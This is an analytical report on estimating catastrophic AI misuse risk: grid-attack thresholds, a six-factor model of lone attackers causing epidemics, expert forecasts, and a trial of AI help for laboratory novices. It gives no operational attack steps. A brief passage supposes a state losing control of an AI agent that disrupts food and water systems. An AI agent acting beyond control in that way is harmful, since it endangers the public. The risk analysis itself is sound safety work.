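GovAI considers two ways an attack could cause such a long blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a blackout that spreads across the grid and then stop operators from restoring power. Van der Merwe didn't find a single narrow technical skill that is the main obstacle to either. The main limit seems to be organisational, because the attackers would have to combine many kinds of expertise against dozens or hundreds of targets.

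This makes a capability threshold hard to write. If one rare skill were the obstacle, a company could test each new model for it. It is much harder to test whether a model could help a group run a large operation for months, and success at a single target may not predict success at the whole operation.

The organisational limit could weaken faster than test scores suggest. Suppose an attack works only if it succeeds at all of 50 targets, and the outcomes are independent. With a 90% chance of success at each target, the whole attack has a 0.5% chance. If AI raised the chance at each target to 99%, the whole attack would have a 61% chance. A test on one target would show a modest improvement, even though the chance of the full attack had risen more than a hundredfold. The example is simplified, because real attackers might not need every target, and the outcomes wouldn't be independent if many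 sites used the same equipment or shared the same defences.

### Who would be willing

The most capable states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack, according to GovAI, so it is unclear how more help from AI would affect the risk. Outside an active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to deter them. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, made the same point in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), warning that the US would not necessarily respond "only in cyberspace".

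Recent events broadly support this view. Axios reports that hackers linked to the Chinese government have broken into US critical infrastructure. A US energy official told McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that hackers had probably gained access to the grid and were waiting, although there had been no large-scale breach. The absence of an attack suggests that these states lack willingness more than access. It is weaker evidence about the $100 billion attack, because having access to some systems falls far short of being able to black out much of the country for a week.

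States have attacked power systems during conflicts. The US reportedly used a cyberattack to cut power in Venezuela on 3 January 2026, alongside conventional military action (Fortune, *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights*, 2026). The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* says Iranian hackers shut down a minor British power plant for several days during the Iran war, and argues that the fear of retaliation doesn't fully deter Iran. Both attacks were far smaller than the $100 billion scenario. They suggest that a state's willingness to attack power systems depends heavily on whether there is a war and on how much damage it intends.

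The likelihood of the largest attack therefore depends mostly on the likelihood of war. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of war with a state that could carry out the attack, a 20% chance that the state would then try, and a 50% chance that it would succeed. The yearly likelihood of the attack is then 0.2%. If AI raised the chance of success to 60%, the likelihood would rise to 0.24%. If the chance of war doubled, it would rise to 0.4%. An AI company can test whether AI raises the chance of success, but not whether war has become more likely.

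Attackers may also limit the size of an attack to avoid retaliation. In the grid scenario that Murray and colleagues model, the attackers want to do billions of dollars of damage but not enough to make retaliation certain. Attackers therefore become less willing to act as the impact rises, and a company that sets its threshold at the worst attack it can imagine may have chosen an attack that hardly any state wants to carry out.

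Terrorists may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable or less afraid of retaliation, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* raises the possibility that AI could also make states more willing to attack by helping them hide who was responsible. In that case, the same AI model would increase both capability and willingness, and an analyst who held willingness fixed would underestimate its effect.

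An outage could also be accidental. Nakasone told Axios that a state that already had access to systems critical to food and water supplies could disrupt them if it lost control of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. An estimate that multiplies the number of able attackers by their willingness would leave out such accidents, and the threat of retaliation does little to prevent them.

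### A smaller attack as the trigger

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. The states most able to carry out the attack may not need AI, and are mostly unwilling. Less skilled groups may be more willing, but an AI system that enabled them to organise an operation this large would probably pose other, more serious risks. One example is computer worms, which spread by themselves, so an attacker doesn't have to attack hundreds of targets one at a time.

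The argument about less skilled groups is persuasive only if a company's threshold for one of the other dangers triggers safeguards first, and those safeguards also make grid attacks harder. A filter for questions about biological weapons, for example, would not protect a power station. A general threshold for high-impact cyberattacks, like Google DeepMind's, could work better than one based on the grid alone.

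GovAI suggests that grid attacks causing $10 billion in losses might provide more useful thresholds, because they appear qualitatively easier to carry out. If losses rise in proportion to the number of people affected, such an attack would leave about 10 million people without power for a week. The smaller attack has the higher expected loss if it is more than ten times as likely as the $100 billion one. That is plausible, because the smaller attack needs less organisation and carries less risk of retaliation, but this is a judgement about attackers as well as AI.

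A lower threshold would also extend safeguards to more models, restricting security staff who use the same AI capabilities to find and fix flaws in the grid. If an attack would do a tenth as much damage, a safeguard has to prevent ten times as many attacks to justify the same price. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the expected loss breaks even if the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack is 1 in 1,000, or if the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack is 1 in 100.

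## A model of lone attackers using AI to cause an epidemic

With biological weapons, many specialists worry about a person who wants to start an epidemic but lacks the skills, whereas the states that could black out much of a country mostly don't want to. In 2025 Righetti estimated how much more likely such an epidemic would become if AI supplied those skills. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists this model among the early attempts to quantify the risks of AI.

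In the model, a lone attacker is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic is an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker causes an epidemic without AI help (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%). With AI help and no new safeguards, the estimate rises to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

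"AI help" here means help from a model that has passed two tests. In a three-month laboratory trial, it enables 10 more in every 100 science graduates to make a virus about as complex as influenza. It also helps novices write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.

The model multiplies six factors:

| Factor | Meaning | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
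| Actors | People with a given level of training and enough money | High |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Low |
| Operational success | Share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles, such as the police | Medium |
| Radicalisation | Share who would try in a given year | Low |
| Escalation | Chance that a released virus causes an epidemic | Low |
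| Deaths | Average number killed by such an epidemic | High |

The first three factors describe capability, and radicalisation describes willingness. Multiplying the first five gives the yearly likelihood of an epidemic, and the sixth is the epidemic's impact.

### Who could make a virus

Righetti sorts the people who could afford the equipment by training. About 150,000 have a PhD in laboratory biology, 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million have neither. He started from US records of degrees, reduced the count to account for people who trained long ago or have too little money, and scaled it up to the world. The totals could be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the model's other inputs.

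Experts disagreed much more about laboratory success. Some told Righetti that even a PhD biologist would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could learn from online material. Those who think the work is difficult emphasise manual skills that people learn only through practice. Those who disagree reply that much of the evidence for this comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that the techniques have become easier since.

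Righetti found only one explicit published estimate, in which 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. He also used a survey of 68 experts and forecasters from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). He settled on 20% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates, with a 90% interval of 0.1% to 4% for the graduates. Laboratory trials with novices could narrow that interval, and researchers have since run one.

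### Why AI would have to help impatient people

A person's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying, and Righetti expects most would-be attackers to give up within months. He counts only people who put in at least one month of effort, and estimates that half of those remaining drop out each time the duration doubles, which leaves about 32% after three months, 16% after six and 8% after a year.

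This estimate draws on the survey and on case studies of past plots, 13 of them involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 14 by lone attackers, who mostly used explosives. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions. The case studies may understate attackers' persistence because police ended some plots early, or overstate it because people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely appear in the records.

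Combining these drop-out rates with the survey's median success rates shows where a science graduate's 1% comes from:

| How long the person keeps trying | Share of would-be attackers | Chance of success | Contribution to overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| 3–6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6–12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
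| Everyone | 100% | | About 1% |

More than half of the successes come from the few people who persist for at least a year. If AI helped only them, even guaranteeing their success would raise the overall rate for graduates to only about 8%, short of the 11% that Righetti assumes with AI help. To reach that rate, AI has to help people who would otherwise quit after a few months, so it must make the work much faster as well as easier.

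The same drop-out rates suggest that 11% may be too high. Righetti adds the 10 extra percentage points from the imagined trial to the 1%. But participants in the trial have three months and a financial reward for success, so most would probably keep trying for the full period. He expects only 32% of would-be attackers to last that long. If AI adds 10 points to the success rate of those who do, and nothing for those who quit earlier, the overall rate rises by 3.2 points, to about 4%. The increase could be larger, because AI might enable some people to finish in under three months, and early progress might persuade others to continue.

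### When success at one step predicts success at the next

Operational success covers everything that a laboratory trial leaves out, such as obtaining materials, avoiding arrest and releasing the virus. Nobody has direct data on this, so Righetti compares it with other plots. In one database, 10 of the 48 individuals who tried to acquire a biological weapon succeeded (21%). He treats other records, including those of high-value robberies and plots to assassinate US presidents, as rough limits.

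A success rate of around 20% would be reasonable for novices in general, but the model should use the rate for novices who have already made a virus. They are probably more capable and determined than other novices, and so more likely to succeed at the next step too.

In an invented example, 10 people in a group of 100 are exceptional and have a 60% chance of succeeding at each of two steps. The other 90 have a 2% chance at each. The group's average success rate is 7.8% at each step, and multiplying the two averages suggests that 0.6% of the group would complete both. The true figure is 3.6%, six times as high, because about three-quarters of the people who pass the first step are exceptional. Everyone who passes the first step, taken together, has a 47% success rate at the second.

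*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a single figure for a step can also be too low when attackers have several ways past it. Righetti uses judgement to raise the operational success rate to account for its correlation with laboratory success. Some reviewers struggled with this, and one found the two "too intertwined" to estimate separately.

Correlation also explains why Righetti leaves operational success unchanged in the AI scenario, even though he assumes that AI helps with planning. The 11 graduates in 100 who can make a virus in that scenario are more ordinary than the 1 in 100 who can without AI, so they would make more mistakes outside the laboratory. He assumes that the two effects roughly cancel out.

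The report gives inconsistent figures for this factor. Its opening summary table gives 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other two groups, but for those two groups the tables in the body give 26% and the accompanying text gives 50%. The summary table also mislabels these success rates as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which, taken literally, would mean that PhDs are twice as likely to fail as novices.

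### How many people would try

Righetti defines the radicalisation rate as the share of people who, in a given year, would spend at least a month trying to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic. He uses 0.3 per million for PhDs, 0.03 per million for science graduates and 0.01 per million for everyone else.

These rates are low because few terrorists want to kill as many people as possible, and a contagious disease would also kill people on their own side. Lone attackers may care less about killing their own side, since they have fewer allies to protect. Righetti gives people with PhDs the highest rate because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed at it. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 US anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher.

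Reviewers disagreed about this ranking. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, for example because they tend to be better off, and two thought the opposite. If PhDs were only as willing as other science graduates, the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI would fall from 0.17% to 0.07% under Righetti's central values. The chance with AI would fall only from 1.4% to 1.2%, because most of the people able to cause an epidemic with AI would be novices. AI would therefore multiply the risk by about 18 instead of 8.

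Multiplying the rates by the size of each group implies that about 2.6 people a year worldwide would spend a month or more trying to make an epidemic virus, including 0.6 science graduates. Over 30 years that is 18 graduates, but Righetti judged from past cases that only about two might have chosen such a weapon if it had been within reach.

Missing records could explain a gap of that size. Public reports suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the US involving the poison ricin, while some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intend to use it. Police may stop a plot without publicising it, and many would-be attackers give up before anyone notices.

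Other parts of Righetti's report suggest lower rates. One of his comparisons is with plots to assassinate US presidents. The body of the report puts these at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million people a year, while the appendix puts them at one per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because 32 plots in nearly 80 years among an average of 175 million adults is about one per 400 million person-years. The appendix also estimates an overall radicalisation rate of 0.001 per million, with an interval up to 0.02. The model's rate for science graduates is 30 times that estimate and above the top of its interval.

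If both groups of non-PhDs had the appendix's rate, and AI doubled it, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.12% to 0.30% instead of from 0.17% to 1.4%. Most of the increase would then come from AI making PhDs more capable.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to the future because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Righetti notes that an event or heavy media coverage could inspire copycats, although Covid-19 does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

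### From a release to an epidemic

Most viruses would not spread widely if someone released them. Righetti estimates a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that can, and an 80% chance that it then spreads despite countermeasures. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds to 20%, with an interval of 10–40%. He relies heavily on private conversations with experts and withholds some details for security reasons, so outsiders can't check this factor as thoroughly as the others. Answers in the survey about whether a suitable design exists clustered at two very different levels.

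Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million, based mainly on natural pandemics. Most of the estimates he compared lie between 1 million and 4.5 million, but excluding the very rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. He rates this evidence as high, though nobody has ever caused an epidemic deliberately, so it is unclear how well natural pandemics represent one.

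### The calculation for each group

The table uses the central values from Righetti's summary table. For example, the yearly probability of 0.60% for PhDs comes from multiplying 20,100 able people by 0.3 per million.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | About 220 million |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% | |
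| **Without AI** | | | | |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | |
| Able people | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 152,100 |
| Radicalisation per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Yearly chance of a release | 0.60% | 0.20% | 0.07% | 0.87% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| **With AI** | | | | |
| Laboratory success | 40% | 11% | 1% | |
| Able people | 40,200 | 726,000 | 660,000 | 1,426,200 |
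| Radicalisation per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| Yearly chance of a release | 1.21% | 4.36% | 1.32% | 6.88% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% | 1.38% |

Without AI, PhDs make up 13% of the people able to cause an epidemic but account for 70% of the risk. With AI, science graduates account for 63% of the risk. AI increases the number of able people more than ninefold but the risk only eightfold, because the people it adds are less willing to attack than the PhDs.

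The differences between the report's figures matter more in the AI scenario. If operational success for non-PhDs is 26%, as in the body's tables, the chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. If it is 50%, the chance rises from 0.20% to 2.0%. In one place, the body also gives the laboratory success rate for everyone else as 0.05% instead of 0.1%, but this barely changes the total.

### Why the totals differ from the reported results

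Righetti reports medians from 100,000 simulations, which differ from the totals in the table:

| | Central values multiplied | Righetti's reported median |
|---|---|---|
| Able people, without AI | 152,000 | 89,000 |
| Able people, with AI | 1.43 million | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, without AI | 0.17% | 0.15% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.38% | 1.05% |
| Deaths per year, without AI | 4,300 | 2,000 |
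| Deaths per year, with AI | 34,400 | 14,000 |

The multiplied totals are too high because some of Righetti's central values are closer to averages than medians. Multiplication alone doesn't cause the difference, since the product of the medians equals the median of the product if the factors are independent and each is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. His interval for deaths per epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 million, well below the 2.5 million in the table. For laboratory success among science graduates, the midpoint is 0.6%, compared with 1% in the table.

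Adding the three groups has the opposite effect. Righetti's median chances of a successful attack are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These sum to 0.5%, but his median for all three together is about 1%. This happens because each group's chance is low in most simulations but occasionally very high, and the total is high whenever any one of the three is. Without AI help, the two effects nearly cancel out in the yearly chance of an epidemic.

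Righetti's figures for "expected deaths", 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, are each the median of many simulated expectations. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average instead, because expected annual loss is an average. If the results are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, his intervals imply averages about four times as high, at around 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. Someone betting on whether an epidemic will happen next year should likewise use the average probability, which would be about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it.

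### How much of the rise comes from motivation

In the AI scenario, Righetti also doubles the radicalisation rate for science graduates and for everyone else, because more people might try if they knew that AI made success much more likely. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. The reasoning is plausible, but he gives no evidence for a doubling in particular. He leaves the PhDs' radicalisation rate unchanged, although their rate of laboratory success also doubles.

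Recalculating with each change on its own separates capability from motivation:

| What AI changes | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17% | |
| Only motivation | 0.23% | 0.05 points |
| Only capability | 0.81% | 0.64 points |
| Both | 1.38% | 1.20 points |

Capability alone accounts for 53% of the rise and motivation alone for 4%. The remaining 43% appears only when both change, because people whom AI makes more willing to attack are also more likely to succeed. The split is almost the same with an operational success rate of 26%. Without the doubling, Righetti's reported result with AI would be about 0.6% a year instead of 1.05%.

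He found a similar pattern when he varied the two factors for science graduates alone. Raising their laboratory success to 10% gave a median of fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. Raising their radicalisation rate to 1 per million gave fewer than 33,000. Raising both gave more than 100,000. A company that tests only its model's capability could therefore underestimate the model's effect, even if the test is perfect.

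One reviewer considered raising the radicalisation rate in the AI scenario but decided that would be too speculative. Another thought attempts would become more common in every group, with perhaps the biggest increase among science graduates. AI could also make would-be attackers less willing to try, for example if they expected AI companies to report them to the police.

### What the reviewers thought

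Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft, gave their own range for each factor, and gave an overall estimate that could differ from the product of the factors. They then saw each other's answers and could revise their own.

Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without AI (90% interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%). This sixfold rise is close to Righetti's sevenfold one. GovAI's website has a summary of Righetti's report that gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, so readers may see either pair of numbers.

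The six experts expected AI to have a smaller effect than the group as a whole did. Their median estimate of the number of able people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with Righetti's rise from 89,000 to 981,000. Their median chance of an epidemic only tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

The similar medians only weakly support the model, because the reviewers saw Righetti's numbers before giving their own and may have stayed close to them. The reviewers' individual answers also varied far more than the medians suggest. For some factors, one reviewer's whole 90% interval lay above another's.

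### More risk with the same impact

Righetti uses 2.5 million deaths per epidemic in both scenarios. The sevenfold rise in expected deaths therefore comes entirely from likelihood, and an assessment that scored only impact would show no change.

Some reviewers expected a biologist to choose and produce a deadlier virus than a novice would. If they are right, the average epidemic would kill fewer people in the AI scenario, because novices would cause most of the epidemics. Expected deaths would then rise by a smaller factor than the likelihood of an epidemic.

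In another scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses, so Righetti raises the chance of escalation to 30% and the average number of deaths to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because of the higher impact.

The UK's National Risk Register scores the likelihood of a malicious attack out of 5, based on its chance over two years. A yearly chance of 0.15% is about 0.3% over two years, which scores 2, and a yearly chance of 1.05% is about 2.1%, which scores 3. The impact is catastrophic in both cases. Righetti's 90% interval with AI help runs from about 0.3% to 24% over two years, so the likelihood score could be anything from 2 to 4.

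He values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, and concludes that AI help of this kind would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition is about the harm an event would do, while his figure is an average over many possible years, most of them without an epidemic. A single epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would meet the definition whether its yearly chance was 0.15% or 1%.

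The $100 billion figure is more useful for deciding what a safeguard is worth. A safeguard that prevented 1% of the added deaths would be worth about $1 billion a year. With the appendix's much lower radicalisation rate for novices, AI would add about a seventh as much risk, and the same safeguard would be worth roughly $150 million a year.

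## Expert forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics and the laboratory trial that tested them

Righetti estimated the chance of an epidemic by multiplying six factors. A quicker method is to ask well-informed people for the final probability. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, published such a survey. It later asked a second group to predict the result of a laboratory trial, which gave a rare chance to check experts' beliefs about AI and biology against a measured outcome.

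### A fivefold rise in the experts' estimates

Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical advances in AI.

The median expert's answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. Some of the other advances raised it by about as much. According to the institute's summary, the superforecasters' results were similar.

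The experts also thought safeguards would work well. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. However, the scenario assumed that the most capable models would be proprietary. A company can't enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and modify.

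The experts gave a lower probability for an AI system that lets half of non-experts make a virus than for one that does well on a test, although the first sounds much more dangerous. Perhaps they thought that a model with such a high score would also help skilled people make something worse than influenza. People may also be unable to reliably tell 1.25% from 1.5%.

The groups expected AI to reach these capabilities much later than it did. Williams and colleagues report that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% overall and beat 94% of the experts in direct comparisons.

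This mistake also affects the 0.3% baseline, which should already include the chance that AI passes the test. Someone who believes the risk is 1.5% if AI passes and 0.3% overall must think AI has at most a 20% chance of passing (20% × 1.5% = 0.3%). Once AI had passed, consistent experts should have raised their estimates to about 1.5%. The institute's second group, surveyed no earlier than August 2025, still gave a median of 0.3%. This group consisted mostly of different kinds of people, with a larger share of superforecasters, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that what people say they would believe after an event poorly predicts what forecasters believe once it has happened.

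### Combining forecasts and scoring them

Expert elicitation is a structured way of obtaining such estimates. In one common form, the Delphi method, people revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons, much as Righetti's reviewers did. Exchanging reasons is harder in biology. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that participants in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the risk of catastrophic pathogens without writing down their reasons, because the organisers feared that the discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

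The organisers then have to combine the answers, and for rare events the choice of method can greatly change the result. A quarter of the second group put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. If one of the 77 people had answered 50%, that answer would have added 0.65 percentage points to the mean but hardly changed the median. The median limits the effect of one careless answer, but it also doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are.

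A forecast of 0.3% a year is almost impossible to prove wrong. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. After a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225, both nearly perfect. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.012, so it would take about 250 such years to favour it by 20 to 1, while a single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1.

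Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. Nobody can score a forecast that assumes AI will reach a stated capability unless AI reaches it. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened without that capability, so the claimed fivefold rise remains untested.

Researchers can instead score the same people on questions that will soon have answers. With enough questions, they can check the forecasters' calibration, or whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Good scores on such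 questions are some reason to trust a person's other forecasts, but they can't show whether that person can tell a 0.3% risk from a 1.5% one.

### The trial with 153 novices

The experts in Williams and colleagues' study had linked much of the risk to AI helping people with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI provides that help. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people assessing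 the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks representing the steps of making a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This result doesn't rule out an effect from AI. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Other results favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 69% kept cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also did so about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a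 typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial is more informative about large effects. Righetti, who co-authored the trial paper, had assumed in his model that AI would add 10 percentage points to graduates' success rate in a three-month trial. A standard calculation from the counts above gives a 95% interval for AI's effect of about −10 to +7 percentage points. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped less than he assumed, at least for novices with eight weeks. They might have helped more with more time, or less in a realistic project, since Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

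### Who predicted the result

Before the trial's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
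| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The superforecasters were closest on both success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The virologists greatly overestimated how easily novices would learn the work, but they came closest on the ratio, which measures how much AI would multiply novices' success.

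The superforecasters' greater accuracy is only modest evidence that forecasting skill is more useful than subject knowledge, because the groups were small and this was one trial. Superforecasters may also tend to expect little change, which makes their forecasts more accurate whenever little changes. The same tendency may explain why they did worse than experts at predicting AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

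Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The range of answers narrowed considerably, which may be because people learned from the trial or just because they moved towards the group's answers.

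Parry and colleagues also identified the 15 people who did best on 12 questions with known answers, using a score that rewards ranges for being both narrow and correct. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. These estimates were somewhat lower than those of the other participants, though a quarter of the 15 had started at about 0.7% or higher.

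### Why five times the skill might mean only twice the risk

The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. Given this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

The gap makes sense if most of the risk doesn't come from novices. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases from laboratories as human-caused, and trained biologists and states could also cause an outbreak. Helping novices would barely affect any of these risks. If novices account for a third of the total risk and become five times as successful, the total rises to 2.3 times its old level (2/3 + 5 × 1/3). The same one-third share roughly fits another of the forecasters' answers. If 50% of novices succeeded, ten times as many as without AI, the total risk would be four times the baseline. The forecasters'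 median estimate for that case was 1.3%, which is 4.3 times the baseline.

Righetti's six-factor model gives a similar figure. People without a biology PhD account for about 30% of the model's pre-AI risk, so a fivefold rise in their success alone would multiply the total risk by 2.2. His larger, sevenfold rise also assumes that more of them would be willing to try.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* predicts a far bigger effect. It argues that a few hundred leading virologists have the relevant skills today, and that the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude if AI gave those skills to hundreds of millions of people. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are willing to attack, that fraction matters in so large a group. But if about 1 in 15 novices can complete the core tasks in a well-stocked laboratory using only the internet,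 as the trial suggests, far more than a few hundred people may already be partly able to make a virus. Something else must then be preventing attacks, such as the difficulty of the remaining steps or a lack of people who want to attack. AI that improves laboratory skills would not necessarily change either.

### What a trial of 2025 models can show in late 2026

The trial's estimate of AI's effect applies to models that are now well out of date. Participants had o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 for most of the trial, and GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models, the tools built around them and users' skill are all improving.

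Better models could remove some of the obstacles participants faced. For example, the models in the trial often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and novices couldn't spot the errors. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text doesn't. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to keep cells alive.

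The internet group's success rate doesn't depend on the AI models, so it remains useful as a baseline. The finding that a model can score highly on a test yet provide little practical benefit also remains useful. The novices' models included o3, which beat 94% of virologists on the test. Williams and colleagues' experts had linked a fivefold rise in risk to that test, but passing it evidently didn't mean that a model could give novices a virologist's skills.

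After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Such slow progress is possible, but forecasters have been wrong in both directions. AI matched virologists on the test sooner than they expected, which was after 2030, and they overestimated what novices could do with AI's answers. Neither a rapid rise nor a slow one would therefore be very surprising. Repeating the trial with current models would be much more useful than another survey.

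### A survey that put the chance of catastrophe at 21%

In 2026 a much larger number began to circulate. NDTV Profit reported a 21% probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 from cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons, citing a survey of 272 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The figure comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, who ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. It seems to clash with the epidemic forecasts, but the two surveys asked very different questions:

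| | Williams and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A human-caused epidemic | Harm from using AI for cyberattacks or any kind of weapon |
| Minimum harm | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy |
| Period | 2028 only | Five years, to September 2030 |
| Combined answer | Median | Mean |
| Main estimate | 0.3%, or 1.5% with certain AI advances | 21%, or 12% with practical, cost-effective safeguards |

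Part of the difference arises because the figures cover different periods. A steady risk of 1.5% a year adds up to 7.3% over five years, compared with the forecast of 21%. The 21% forecast also applies only if governments and companies do nothing new about AI risks, a condition that NDTV Profit left out.

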